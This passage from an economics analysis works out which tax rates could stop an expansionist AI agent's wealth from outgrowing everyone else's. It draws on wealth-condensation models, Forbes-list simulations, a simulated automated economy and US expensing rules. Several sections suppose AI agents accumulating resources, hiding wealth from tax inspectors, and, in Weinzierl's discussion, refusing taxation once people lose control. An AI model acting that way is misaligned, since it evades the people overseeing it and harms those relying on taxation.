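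Any tax therefore prevents complete dominance if people save the revenue, but keeping the agent's share small takes nearly the full offsetting rate. With the same 15-point advantage, a 7.5 percent tax holds the agent to half of all wealth, and a 13.5 percent tax holds it to a tenth. A flat tax on everyone has the same effect if the other owners receive and save all the revenue, because they get back what they paid plus what the agent paid.

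Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, derived the same formula from a very different model. In it, people meet in random pairs and bet a fraction of the poorer person's wealth. Boghosian and others had already proved that one owner ends up with everything even when the bets are fair, because rich people stake a smaller fraction of their wealth and can survive more losses. The 2016 model adds a tilt in the odds toward the richer person, of strength ζ, and a redistributed wealth tax that reaches the rate τ for the richest. When ζ exceeds τ, the richest owner's share c changes at the rate

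c′ = c[ζ(1 − c) − τ]

This is a logistic equation, whose S-shaped curve also describes a population growing toward a limit. The oligarch's share settles at 1 − τ/ζ, and no oligarch emerges if the tax τ is at least as strong as the tilt ζ. The agent's share follows the same equation, with D in place of ζ and w in place of τ. The match supports the algebra but is weak evidence about real economies, because total wealth in the betting model never changes and the advantage comes from already being rich.

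### Luck and lasting advantage

If nobody has a built-in advantage, a much lower tax is enough to keep wealth from collecting in a few hands. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) considers the betting model with fair odds and a wealth tax whose revenue the government shares equally. Any rate above zero prevents this concentration, because people with almost nothing receive a payment and owe almost no tax. A simple income tax on winnings does not prevent it.

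Fortunes that grow by luck alone give a similar result. *A Fokker–Planck approach to a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (Barros, Martins and Anteneodo, 2026) simulated 10,000 owners whose wealth was multiplied each round by a random factor averaging 1.05. A 1 percent tax with no redistribution slowed everyone's growth equally, and the wealth distribution kept spreading without limit. When the government divided the revenue equally, the distribution settled within a few hundred rounds.

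A small redistributed tax can therefore contain inequality that comes from luck, but it does much less against an agent whose wealth grows faster than everyone else's every year. If the agent has a 15-point growth advantage, its share of wealth would rise to 93 percent under a 1 percent tax, even if people saved all the revenue.

Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, give a formula that separates the tax from the use of its revenue. In their model, people trade with one another and earn random investment returns. The number of people richer than some large amount W falls in proportion to W^(−μ), so a higher exponent μ means fewer enormous fortunes. When there is no income tax, their result reduces to

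μ = 1 + (J + f·φ)/σ²

Here J is the rate at which people trade, σ² measures how widely investment luck varies, φ is the capital tax rate, and f is the fraction of its revenue that the government redistributes. The tax appears only in the product f·φ, so it has no effect on inequality unless the government redistributes some of the revenue. Bouchaud and Mézard suggest values of about 0.01 for both J and σ², which give an exponent of 2. Fortunes ten times as large are then a hundred times as rare. A fully redistributed 2 percent tax raises the exponent to 4, so fortunes ten times as large become ten thousand times as rare.

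They also found that a capital tax whose revenue isn't redistributed can widen inequality if the government already redistributes income tax revenue. The capital tax slows income growth, so the income tax raises less money to redistribute.

### Would people save what they receive?

The formula 1 − w/D applies when people save every dollar the government pays them. If they saved half, the agent's share of wealth under a 3 percent tax on the agent alone would settle at 89 percent instead of 80, and if they saved a tenth, near 98 percent. People without wages would probably need to spend most of the money.

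One solution is to give people capital that they cannot sell. Growiec and colleagues compare a capital tax that funds a basic income with universal basic capital, which gives everyone rights to a share of capital income. They conclude that both reduce income inequality, but only universal basic capital makes ownership more equal. Capital ownership would remain concentrated even if capital income were taxed at close to 100 percent and the proceeds were shared equally. They add that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings.

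Part of this contrast comes from the setup of the comparison. The framework assumes that inequality of ownership stays constant unless a policy targets it, so a tax cannot slow anyone's compounding. In practice a capital tax would slow compounding, and some recipients would save. But the restriction on transfers does address the problem with cash, because people cannot spend capital they are not allowed to sell.

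The government could also invest the revenue itself. *On growth-optimal tax rates and the issue of wealth inequalities* (2015) models a wealth tax that moves wealth into a public sector, which then grows at its own rate. If the performance gap between the two sectors is moderate, some positive tax rate maximizes growth, even when the private sector generates more growth than the public one. Publicly owned capital counts as other people's wealth when calculating the agent's share, so investing the revenue has the same effect on that share as recipients saving it.

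In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel argue that if larger investors earn higher returns, capital still becomes completely concentrated in the long run under a flat consumption tax, even if the government pays the revenue back in equal amounts. They conclude that preventing this requires a tax bill that rises as a proportion of wealth. Their argument does not contradict the 80 percent result, because a consumption tax takes nothing from an agent that only buys assets.

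The tax might also lower returns for everyone. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (dos Santos, 2026) adds this possibility to the model that Barros and colleagues used. Redistribution pulls fortunes toward the average, but lower average growth makes random gains and losses larger relative to that growth. If the tax lowers returns enough, inequality first falls and then rises as the tax rate increases. In the paper's main example, inequality is lowest at a tax of about 56 percent per round.

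That example assumes the tax does enormous damage to growth. At a 56 percent tax, the average growth factor falls from 1.05 to about 0.38, so average wealth shrinks by 62 percent each round. dos Santos says the reversal becomes possible at a sensitivity of about 0.37, meaning that each percentage point of tax lowers the growth factor by 0.0037. However, his quadratic equation has a solution between 0 and 100 percent only when the sensitivity exceeds 1.05. At that level, a 100 percent tax would destroy the principal as well as the return. The reversal is possible at extreme rates, but it gives little reason to expect that a tax of a few percent would increase inequality.

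He also considers a government that loses part of the revenue to administration. The effect is much the same as when recipients spend part of their payments. Redistribution becomes weaker, but a higher tax does not make inequality worse.

### A ceiling on large fortunes

A progressive wealth tax can stop a fortune from growing past a certain size. Suppose the tax takes a rate w of everything above a threshold T and nothing below it. A fortune W that would grow at the rate g without the tax gains gW a year and pays w(W − T). When w is higher than g, the gain and the payment are equal at

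W* = wT/(w − g)

With a threshold of $1 billion, a 25 percent tax and 20 percent growth, the ceiling is $5 billion. A fortune of that size gains $1 billion a year and pays 25 percent of the $4 billion above the threshold, which is also $1 billion. A smaller fortune grows toward the ceiling and a larger one shrinks toward it.

| Tax rate above $1 billion | Result for a fortune that grows at 20% before tax |
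|---|---|
| 15% | No ceiling; growth slows toward 5% a year |
| 20% | No ceiling; the fortune gains a constant $200 million a year |
| 21% | Ceiling of $21 billion |
| 25% | Ceiling of $5 billion |
| 30% | Ceiling of $3 billion |
| 40% | Ceiling of $2 billion |

The ceiling on an agent's wealth is very sensitive to its growth rate when that rate is close to the tax rate. If the agent's growth rose from 20 percent to 24, a 25 percent tax would cap its wealth at $25 billion instead of $5 billion. At 25 percent growth there would be no ceiling. Legislators would therefore need to set the tax rate well above the expected growth rate, or have it rise automatically with returns. Wealth also approaches the ceiling slowly. With 20 percent growth and a 25 percent tax, a fortune that starts at $1 billion takes 14 years to reach $3 billion, halfway to the ceiling.

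A progressive capital income tax does not cap wealth unless its top rate reaches 100 percent, because it takes only part of each year's gain and leaves the rest to compound. An agent that earns a 30 percent annual return and pays 90 percent of it in tax still increases its wealth by 3 percent a year.

A fixed dollar ceiling may be stricter than necessary. If the aim is only to limit the agent's share of wealth, the threshold can rise with everyone else's wealth. The agent's fortune then settles at w/(w − D) times the threshold, where w is the tax rate and D is the gap between the agent's growth rate and everyone else's. If the agent's wealth grows at 20 percent and everyone else's at 5, the tax rate needs to exceed only the 15-point gap, and a 25 percent rate would hold the agent to 2.5 times the threshold.

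The ceiling applies to each taxpayer, so a thousand agents could each hold $5 billion. An agent could also avoid the ceiling by splitting its assets among companies, as it could with any other progressive tax.

### The untaxed pocket

Suppose an agent hides a tenth of its wealth from a 15 percent wealth tax. The hidden part grows at 20 percent a year and the visible part at 5. After n years the ratio of hidden to visible wealth is

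(0.1/0.9)·e^(0.15n)

After about 15 years, the hidden part of the agent's wealth is as large as the rest, and after 30 years it makes up 91 percent. The agent's total wealth eventually grows at nearly 20 percent, almost as fast as it would without the tax.

The effective rate falls from 13.5 percent at the start to 7.5 percent after 15 years and 1.4 percent after 30. Revenue rises by 5 percent a year, along with the visible wealth, so officials might see nothing wrong in their accounts.

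If the agent hid a smaller share of its wealth, the hidden part would still overtake the rest, but later. This would take about 31 years if it hid 1 percent and 46 years if it hid 0.1 percent, so each tenfold reduction adds about 15 years. It would happen sooner if the agent could keep moving money into hiding.

Undervaluing an agent's wealth does less harm than missing a hidden pocket of it. If the tax office always assesses the wealth at 90 percent of its true value, the effective rate stays at 13.5 percent and the agent grows at 6.5 percent indefinitely. Raising the statutory rate by a ninth would correct this. A higher rate would not tax a pocket that nobody has found, and it would widen the gap between the growth rates of hidden and visible wealth. It therefore matters whether hidden wealth can compound, whatever fraction of their wealth owners have hidden from past wealth taxes.

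Regular inspections can limit the share of an agent's wealth that stays hidden. Suppose inspectors find a fraction f of the hidden wealth each year, keep it visible from then on, and prevent new hiding. The hidden share then settles at 1 − f/0.15, by the same arithmetic as for saved revenue. If inspectors found 3 percent a year, 80 percent of the agent's wealth would still be hidden in the long run. They would have to find at least 15 percent a year for the hidden share to shrink toward zero.

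Wealth may also escape the tax legally. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that imports AI services and pays license fees to foreign owners of the technology. A wealth tax on the country's residents does not reach those owners, and ownership of capital gradually moves abroad. In the simulation, the country can reach them with a levy collected where the income arises, such as a withholding tax on the fees.

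### What a lower rate gains

A tax below the offsetting rate still delays concentration. A fortune that grows at the rate g takes ln(1,000)/g years to increase a thousandfold, for example from $1 billion to $1 trillion. At 20 percent growth this takes 35 years. With a 5 percent wealth tax, growth falls to 15 percent and the same increase takes 46 years, about 11 years longer.

A tax at rate w multiplies the time a fortune growing at rate g takes to reach a given size by g/(g − w). A 5 percent tax therefore delays a slow-growing fortune far more than a fast-growing one. At 6 percent growth, the time for a thousandfold increase rises from 115 years to 691. At 50 percent growth, it rises from 14 years to about 15. The growth of the largest human fortunes has been measured, but an AI agent's wealth might grow considerably faster.

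This delay applies to the size of the fortune. A flat tax on everyone does not delay the rise in the agent's share of total wealth if the government spends the revenue.

### Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting model

A government might tax AI-held capital to support people, not to stop the capital from growing. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out the best tax rate for that purpose in *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026). They describe the choice as an optimal harvesting problem, like deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year. A higher tax now lets people consume more today but leaves less capital to produce income later.

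Korinek and Lockwood's model has one AI entity and one representative human. The AI owns all the capital and decides how to use it. They suggest that this could happen if a few owners who already consume all they want came to hold the whole AI industry, or if AI systems increasingly sought to accumulate resources. The human consumes the tax revenue and has no other income. The government cares only about the human's welfare.

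Each year, capital K produces output AK. The AI spends an amount dK on its own goals, which the government cannot tax and which does nothing for people. The government takes a fraction τ of what remains and leaves the rest as next year's capital:

next year's K = (1 − τ)(A − d)K

The AI gets satisfaction from its spending in proportion to the logarithm of the amount, and it values next year's satisfaction at γ times this year's. Its best plan is to spend a fraction 1 − γ of output and reinvest the rest, whatever the tax rate. Its capital is therefore multiplied each year by

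(1 − τ)γA

An expansionist agent corresponds to a γ very close to 1.

People also value consumption by its logarithm, and they value next year's at β times this year's. Human consumption starts at τγAK and then grows at the same rate as the AI's capital. A higher tax raises the starting level and lowers the growth rate. Leaving out terms that the tax does not affect, the government maximizes

ln(τ)/(1 − β) + β·ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

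The maximum is at

τ = 1 − β

If society's discount factor, β, is 0.96, the best tax rate is 4 percent. A more patient society should tax less and let the AI's capital grow for longer. Korinek and Lockwood (2025) stressed in slides for a September 2025 workshop that the rate does not depend on the AI's productivity or goals.

That independence relies on the logarithm. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Korinek and Lockwood let people differ in how willing they are to shift consumption between years. They measure this willingness by σ, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. The best rate becomes

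τ = 1 − β^σ·(γA)^(σ−1)

With a σ of 0.5, a β of 0.96 and a γA of 1.2, the tax must be about 11 percent to cancel the growth advantage. Faster AI growth requires a higher tax because people who expect to be much richer later prefer to take more now.

### Why the harvesting rate is so low

Korinek and Lockwood call the tax a capital income tax, but in practice it is a wealth tax due at the end of the year, because its base includes the capital itself. The productivity term A includes capital that has not worn out as part of output. If γA is 1.2, $100 of capital becomes $120 after the AI's own spending, and the government taxes the whole $120. A 4 percent tax takes $4.80, or 24 percent of the $20 return. An 11 percent tax takes about $13, or nearly two-thirds of the return.

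To stop the AI's capital from growing, the tax would have to take the full $20 return, which is 16.7 percent of $120. The rate is below 20 percent because the tax base includes the return as well as the original $100.

| Tax on capital plus return | Taken from $120 | Yearly growth of AI capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20% |
| 4% | $4.80 | 15% |
| 11% | about $13 | about 7% |
| 16.7% | $20 | None |

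Under the 4 percent tax, AI capital still increases a thousandfold in about 49 years, compared with 38 years without a tax. In the model, people are better off with this growth than without it. A 16.7 percent tax would stop growth and pay them $20 a year forever for each $100 of initial capital. A 4 percent tax would pay $4.80 at first, but that income would grow by 15 percent a year and pass $20 after about ten years. With logarithmic preferences, 16.7 percent would be the best rate only if people were so impatient that they valued next year's consumption at 83 percent of this year's.

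The harvesting rate cannot be used to estimate the offsetting rate, because the AI owns all the capital in the model from the beginning and has no other owners to outgrow. The model also leaves out any harm from the power that might come with so much capital. A government worried about that power would have reason to choose a rate above 4 or 11 percent, but the model cannot be used to calculate how far above.

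Korinek and Lockwood give one reason of their own for taxing more. Part of the AI's return might be rent, which is income beyond what is needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as monopoly profit or the value of scarce land. On top of the basic harvest, the government could tax identifiable rents at close to 100 percent without discouraging investment. But rents are hard to tell apart from rewards for risk or innovation.

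*Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxes on the text and other output that AI models generate, sets the harvesting problem aside because it arises only in the most extreme AI forecasts. The paper instead adopts Korinek and Lockwood's analysis of the earlier period, when people still do most of the consuming.

The economist Matthew Weinzierl accepts the harvesting comparison but questions whether the tax could be enforced. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he distinguishes a future in which people control the AI from one in which they don't. If people are in control, he thinks taxing capital would be easier than Korinek and Lockwood fear, because most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits. With so much wealth available, discouraging some investment would be a minor concern, and the tax might help people accept the economic system as legitimate.

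Weinzierl asks why the AI would allow people to tax its owners if people are not in control. He suspects that taxation "will not really be meaningful" in that case. His objection applies equally to a 4 percent harvest and a 27 percent offsetting tax, because neither takes anything from an agent that can refuse to pay.

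## What rates have data and simulations found to hold concentration down?

Large human fortunes provide the best long record for testing these formulas. Forbes magazine has estimated the wealth of the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982, and economists have used its lists to work out how fast the largest fortunes outgrew the rest and what tax would have held them back. Others have simulated whole economies, including an automated one.

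### The richest Americans since 1982

The 400 richest Americans owned slightly less than 1 percent of US household wealth in 1982 and about 3.5 percent in 2018. In *Progressive Wealth Taxation*, Saez and Zucman (2019) estimated what share the top 400 would have owned if a yearly wealth tax had applied throughout. They subtracted the tax from each fortune every year, let the rest grow at that fortune's actual rate, and then re-ranked the families. Their lowest tax schedule, based on a proposal by Senator Elizabeth Warren, charges 2 percent above $50 million and 3 percent above $1 billion. The other two raise the top rate to 10 or 90 percent. For earlier years, they scaled the $1 billion threshold with average family wealth.

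| Tax rate above $1 billion | Share of US wealth owned by the top 400 in 2018 |
|---|---|
| None (actual) | 3.5% |
| 3% | about 2% |
| 10% | about 1% |
| 90% | about 0.4% |

Of these rates, only the 10 percent one left the share near its 1982 level. The 90 percent rate pushed it far lower but raised almost no revenue after the first year.

Ten percent is much more than the offsetting formula gives. A share that rises from 1 percent to 3.5 percent in 36 years grows by about 3.5 percent a year, so a 3.5 percent tax would have canceled a single owner's advantage. One reason is that the top rate applies only above $1 billion. A $2 billion fortune would pay $119 million under the 10 percent schedule, or about 6 percent of its value. Another reason is turnover. The billionaires of 2018 had been on the list for 15 years on average, so a typical fortune would have paid the tax for less than half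 of the period.

The results for individual owners, in billions of dollars, show how much this matters.

| Owner | Actual wealth in 2018 | With 3% top rate | With 10% top rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos (Amazon) | 160.0 | 86.8 | 24.1 |
| Bill Gates (Microsoft) | 97.0 | 36.4 | 4.3 |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Facebook) | 61.0 | 44.2 | 21.3 |
| Jim Walton (Walmart heir) | 45.2 | 15.1 | 2.0 |

The 10 percent rate would have left Gates with about 4 percent of his fortune and Zuckerberg with about 35 percent. Gates would have kept a smaller share because he had been rich for much longer, and a tax at rate τ on a whole fortune multiplies it by (1 − τ)^t over t years.

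An AI agent that stayed rich indefinitely would resemble Gates or the Waltons. It would pay the tax every year, so the rate could be set closer to its growth advantage, instead of at the 10 percent needed for a changing group of founders. But if new AI agents kept overtaking old ones, the tax would again apply to each fortune late in its growth.

Saez and Zucman assume that nobody evades the tax, that the tax does not change the return on wealth, and that owners cut their spending and giving in proportion to their wealth. The last assumption fits an expansionist agent well, because it has almost no spending to cut. Assuming no evasion is optimistic for both people and AI agents.

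They also derive the rate that raises the most revenue in the long run, which is

τ = 1/(1 + e)

where e is the average number of years that billionaire fortunes have been subject to the tax, weighted by wealth. With an e of 15, the rate is 6.25 percent. For a single agent that had paid the tax for 50 years, the rate that maximized revenue in the fiftieth year would be about 2 percent. A treasury that came to rely on the money would therefore want a lower rate the longer the agent lasted, as in Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting model, even if the agent was still outgrowing everyone else.

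### How fast the largest fortunes grew

Worldwide figures are similar. Zucman (2024) tracks the richest 0.0001 percent of households, now about 3,000, in *A blueprint for a coordinated minimum effective taxation standard for ultra-high-net-worth individuals*, a report that Brazil commissioned when it chaired the G20 group of large economies. These households' wealth grew by 7.1 percent a year after inflation between 1987 and 2024, while average wealth grew by 3.2 percent. The households' wealth rose from 3 percent of world GDP to more than 13 percent.

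These households had a growth advantage of 3.9 percentage points, close to the American figure. But each new list drops people who fell behind and adds people who overtook them, so the group's growth tends to overstate how fast a typical member's fortune grew.

Zucman estimates that billionaires earned about 7.5 percent a year before personal taxes, paid 0.3 percent of their wealth in those taxes and consumed 0.1 percent. On these figures, they already reinvest nearly everything, so having no living costs would make an AI agent's wealth grow only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than theirs. The agent would need higher returns to outgrow billionaires by a wide margin.

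The report proposes that people with more than $1 billion pay at least 2 percent of their wealth each year in personal income and wealth taxes combined. Someone with $10 billion who now pays $30 million would owe another $170 million. Countries could collect the minimum through a wealth tax or through a presumptive income tax, which taxes an assumed return on wealth. For example, a 33 percent tax on an assumed 6 percent return comes to about 2 percent of wealth.

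Zucman calculates that the minimum tax would lower billionaires' after-tax return from 7.2 percent to 5.5 percent. The average person earns 5 to 6 percent after tax, so he thinks the change might be enough to stabilize the distribution of wealth. But billionaires' wealth would still grow faster, because they spend a smaller share of their returns than most people do. If everything else had stayed the same, the tax would have cut their growth advantage from 3.9 percentage points to 2.2, and the group's share of world wealth would have doubled in about 32 years instead of 18. Closing the gap would have taken a minimum tax of about 4.2 percent, and probably more because of turnover.

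The estimates from these lists are in single digits because the growth rates were. If an AI agent's wealth grew by 30 percent a year, a 2 percent minimum tax would lower that to 28 percent. Zucman describes an alternative that takes a larger share of wealth when returns are higher, the Biden administration's proposed 25 percent minimum tax on the income of Americans worth more than $100 million. It would have counted unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner hasn't sold. The 400 richest Americans earned about 11.3 percent a year on their wealth before inflation, so the tax would have taken about 2.8 percent of their wealth each year. At a 30 percent return, it would take 7.5 percent, and the agent's wealth would still grow by 22.5 percent a year.

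### Random returns and the top tail

Luck explains part of how human fortunes rise and fall. Zucman writes the wealth of one person from year to year as

W(next year) = (1 + R − τ)·W(this year) + Y

where R is a return that varies by chance, τ is the tax as a share of wealth, and Y is wages minus consumption. Models of this kind usually settle into a stable distribution whose top tail follows the same W^(−μ) rule as in Bouchaud and Mézard's model. The economists Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu showed in 2011 that risky returns on capital, more than uneven wages, shape this top tail, and that taxes on capital income and estates thin it.

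A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that each year a fortune either gains 20 percent relative to average wealth or loses 22 percent, with equal chances. A standard result for such processes gives μ as the solution of

½(1.20^μ + 0.78^μ) = 1

which is about 1.45. Fortunes ten times as large are then about 28 times as rare. If a 2 percent tax changes the two outcomes to a gain of 18 percent and a loss of 24 percent, μ rises to about 2.35, and fortunes ten times as large become more than 200 times as rare.

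The calculation doesn't work for an owner with a lasting advantage. If an agent gains 15 percent on everyone else every year, the equation becomes 1.15^μ = 1, which has no positive solution, so the agent's wealth never settles. Similarly, Zucman argues that if people's after-tax returns rise with their wealth, the distribution has no stable state and concentration keeps increasing.

Even when a stable state exists, reaching it can take decades. Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues showed in *The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016) that standard models of random growth respond too slowly to explain the rapid rise of top American incomes. The models fit better if some people's incomes grow much faster for a time. Owners of successful AI agents could experience similar growth, and concentration might then rise much faster than a low tax could reduce it.

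### The condensation threshold

Physicists call it wealth condensation when one owner holds a sizable share of all wealth, however many people there are. Bouchaud and Mézard, who first described it, found that it occurs when μ falls below 1. In their formula from the previous section, μ stays above 1 because everyone trades with everyone else. If each person trades with only a few others, μ can fall below 1, and more trade or more redistribution can bring it back up.

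In Boghosian's betting model, an oligarch appears once the advantage of richer bettors, ζ, exceeds the redistribution rate, τ. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues confirmed this in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015) by solving the model's equations numerically and simulating groups of 64 to 512 people.

In their model the oligarch's share rises gradually past the threshold, because the richer bettor's edge grows with the difference in wealth. An advantage 10 percent larger than the redistribution rate gives the oligarch about 9 percent of all wealth, and an advantage twice the rate gives half. In an earlier version, by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer bettor has the same edge however small the difference, and the economy jumps straight to one owner holding everything. A government that waited for signs of concentration before raising its tax would get a warning only in the later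 model.

These models do not give an annual tax rate. Their parameter τ measures redistribution relative to the pace of betting, and Boghosian and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to connect to data. They suggest using the Gini coefficient instead, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Most countries have wealth Ginis between 0.6 and 0.8, and they think a value above 0.6 probably indicates condensation unless redistribution is very low. But a high Gini is weak evidence of condensation, because other models produce similar values without it.

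### A simulated automated economy

One such model, Wossnig's simulation, has 2,000 households and runs for 600 periods, during which capital goes from doing half of all tasks to about 95 percent. Returns vary across households with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and these differences fade slowly. In each period, newcomers with little wealth replace about 2 percent of households. Taxpayers respond to a wealth tax by declaring less and by moving 2 percent of their shares abroad for each percentage point of tax.

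Without taxes, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63 and the richest 1 percent own 24 percent of household wealth. An income tax that pays for a universal basic income lowers the Gini only to 0.58, while a wealth tax lowers it far more.

| Wealth tax rate | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.19 |
| 2% | 0.15 |
| 3% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.17 |

Nearly all the reduction in wealth concentration comes from the first percentage point of the tax. Raising the rate further mostly sends capital abroad, and at a 5 percent rate, 7.6 percent of household wealth is offshore. Including that offshore wealth barely changes the Gini coefficient.

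Low rates do much better in these results than in the Forbes simulation, where the top share still doubled under a 3 percent top rate. Wossnig considers the size of these results an upper bound, partly because households hand shares to the state at book value, with no fall in prices and no forced sales. The state gradually becomes the majority owner of capital, and the Gini covers only what households still own.

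Two other features of the model would not apply to an expansionist agent. A household keeps 92 percent of its return advantage from one period to the next, so it loses half the advantage in about eight periods. An agent that kept earning higher returns would not lose its lead this way, and no poor newcomer would replace it. The model also prevents runaway concentration by having wage earners save and buy shares. If AI eliminated wages, the money for those purchases would have to come from government transfers that people saved. The low rates are therefore better evidence about inequality among people in an automating economy than about holding back an AI agent.

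In a further experiment, the same tax achieves less the later it begins, and the penalty grows faster than the delay.

### When the owner is abroad

Wossnig then adds the foreign AI owner mentioned earlier, a company that charges the country's businesses a license fee. He assumes the fee includes a rent equal to a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about 13 percent of national output. Businesses deduct the fee from their profits, so corporate tax collects little of it. The company's intellectual property, which earns the fee, is worth about 2.2 years of the country's output, but a tax on residents' wealth does not cover it because no resident owns it.

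The foreign company uses the rent to buy local shares, then uses the income from those shares to buy more. The table shows how much of the country's capital foreigners own at the end of the simulation.

| Policy | Foreign share of capital | Revenue from capital taxes, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the rent | 69% | 0% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 64% | 1.5% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 51% | 3.7% |
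| 30% withholding tax on license fees, paid out to residents | 40% | 4.0% |

None of these taxes brings the foreign share close to zero, but the two that apply to the license fee slow the buying considerably. The 30 percent withholding rate is higher than most tax treaties allow. If the company could also book some of the rent in a low-tax country, it would pay less tax, and the foreign share with several of these taxes in force would rise from 34 to 48 percent.

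The 69 percent foreign share assumes that the company reinvests everything locally, as an expansionist agent might if local returns were good. If it instead took all its after-tax rent out of the country as goods, it would end up owning none of the capital. If AI companies gained more pricing power and a growing share of output as automation advanced, the untaxed foreign share would approach 100 percent.

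## Which taxes reach an owner that never spends and never dies?

Deductions shield the foreign AI owner in Wossnig's simulation from most corporate tax, and they can also leave nothing to tax at home if a firm reinvests everything it earns. Most other taxes are due only on an event such as a purchase, a dividend or a death, which an expansionist agent may never trigger.

Suppose an AI runs a debt-free firm worth $1 billion. The firm earns $100 million a year after covering its running costs and replacing worn-out machines. The AI spends all of it on more machines, so the firm pays no dividends. Land accounts for 5 percent of the firm's income.

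| Tax | Due in the first year | Yearly growth after tax |
|---|---|---|
| 20% consumption tax | $0 | 10% |
| 40% inheritance tax | $0 | 10% |
| 21% corporate income tax with expensing | $0 | 10% |
| Land tax at 80% of rent | $4 million | 10%, after a one-time loss |
| 2% wealth tax | $20 million | 8% |
| 21% corporate income tax without expensing | $21 million | 7.9% |

The corporate tax and the wealth tax have similar effects here, but only the corporate tax would take more if the firm's return rose. The wealth tax would have to cover companies as well as people to reach a firm that no person owns.

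### Taxes on spending and on death

A consumption tax reaches large fortunes if their owners eventually spend them. With a 25 percent tax, someone who has $1 million can buy goods worth only $800,000 before tax. If they invest the money and spend it in 30 years, they can buy only 80 percent of what they could have bought without the tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in a working paper that a constant consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages and on the wealth people hold when the consumption tax begins. A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because people face the same rate whenever they spend. In their model of an economy without human labor, a high enough consumption tax brings everyone's consumption as close to equal as the government likes if the revenue is paid back in equal amounts.

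This result depends on owners wanting to consume. The tax reduces how many consumer goods a fortune can buy, but not how many machines it can buy for a business, because consumption taxes such as value added tax normally exempt business investment. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) suggests making consumption taxes progressive by taxing the difference between a person's income and net savings, but that difference is zero for the firm in the example.

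Trammell and Patel add that if a government cannot commit to keeping a consumption tax, the rich may shift their spending to years when the rate is low. An agent that does not die could wait indefinitely for such a year.

Trammell and Patel favor heavy taxes on large inheritances. They cite an estimate that people would have spent around half of what they leave behind if they had lived as long as they planned to. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing the living does. But an agent that does not die never owes the tax. A 40 percent tax once every 30 years costs a family about as much as a yearly wealth tax of 1.7 percent. If the government spends the revenue, the inheritance tax therefore raises the agent's annual growth advantage over such a family by about 1.7 percentage points.

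The tax does apply when people own the firm's shares. Their heirs might have to take money out of the firm to pay it, which would slow the firm's growth. In many countries an owner can avoid this by leaving the shares to a charitable foundation or a long-lived trust.

### How expensing empties the corporate tax

With expensing, a firm pays corporate tax only on the profit it doesn't reinvest. If it earns a profit P, puts a share s of it into new equipment and faces a tax rate t, it owes

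t(1 − s)P

Under a 21 percent tax on earnings that are not reinvested, a firm that earns $100 million owes $10.5 million if it reinvests half, $2.1 million if it reinvests 90 percent, and nothing if it reinvests everything.

Expensing reduces the firm-level effective tax rate to zero on investments that owners fund with their own money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Suppose a firm buys machines for $100 million. Deducting the full price immediately saves it $21 million in tax, so the machines cost it $79 million. If it sells everything a year later for $110 million, it owes $23.1 million in tax and keeps $86.9 million. That is a 10 percent return on its $79 million, the same as it would have earned without the tax. The government has in effect bought 21 percent of the machines and earned the same return as the firm.

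The government collects on that stake only when the firm stops reinvesting. After 20 years of growth at 10 percent a year, the machines have become assets worth $673 million, including the government's stake of $141 million. The AI still decides how to use all of it. A treasury might accept this because its claim grows as fast as the firm does, but it doesn't help a government that wants to slow the growth of AI-held wealth.

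Congress made full expensing permanent in July 2025. Under IRS guidance (2026), businesses can deduct the entire cost of qualifying property acquired after January 19, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, this covers equipment, software and structures with lives of up to 20 years. The law also extended full expensing to factories and restored the immediate deduction for research. Full expensing therefore applies to the chips in a data center but not to the land under it.

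The Congressional Research Service estimates how much of a new investment's lifetime return goes to tax, including taxes that shareholders pay. The figures below are for corporations that invest their owners' money.

| Asset | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research | −13.7% | −30.3% |
| Ready-made software | 24.5% | 7.8% |
| Factories | 27.9% | 7.8% |
| Equipment | 16.1% | 9.3% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 26.8% | 26.8% |
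| Land | 27.2% | 27.1% |

A negative rate is a subsidy, which here comes mostly from a tax credit for research. Because expensing reduces the firm's own rate to zero, the remaining 7.8 percent on factories and software comes from taxes on shareholders, which would not apply to a firm that has none.

Borrowing lowers the effective rate further, to −21.2 percent for equipment that a corporation buys with debt, because the firm can deduct both the cost of the machine and the interest on the loan. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the accounting professor Bret Bogenschneider points out that companies that reinvest have no taxable income, because deductions for investment offset their profits. He suggests phasing out the interest deduction for companies that borrow to invest in AI or robots. That would remove the subsidy for debt, but a firm could still avoid the tax by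 reinvesting its profits.

Expensing does not cover everything an agent might buy. A fund that invests in other companies' shares cannot deduct the cost of those shares, so it owes tax on the dividends it receives and on its gains when it sells. It could put off much of that tax by choosing shares that pay no dividends and holding them for decades.

### What large technology companies paid in 2025

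The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group that campaigns against corporate tax breaks, calculates effective tax rates from companies' annual reports. Its *Corporate Tax Avoidance* gives these federal rates for 2025, when the statutory rate was 21 percent.

| Company | US profit | Effective federal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4 billion | 7.9% |
| Microsoft | $100.9 billion | 2.4% |
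| Amazon | $89.0 billion | 1.4% |
| Meta | $79.4 billion | 3.6% |

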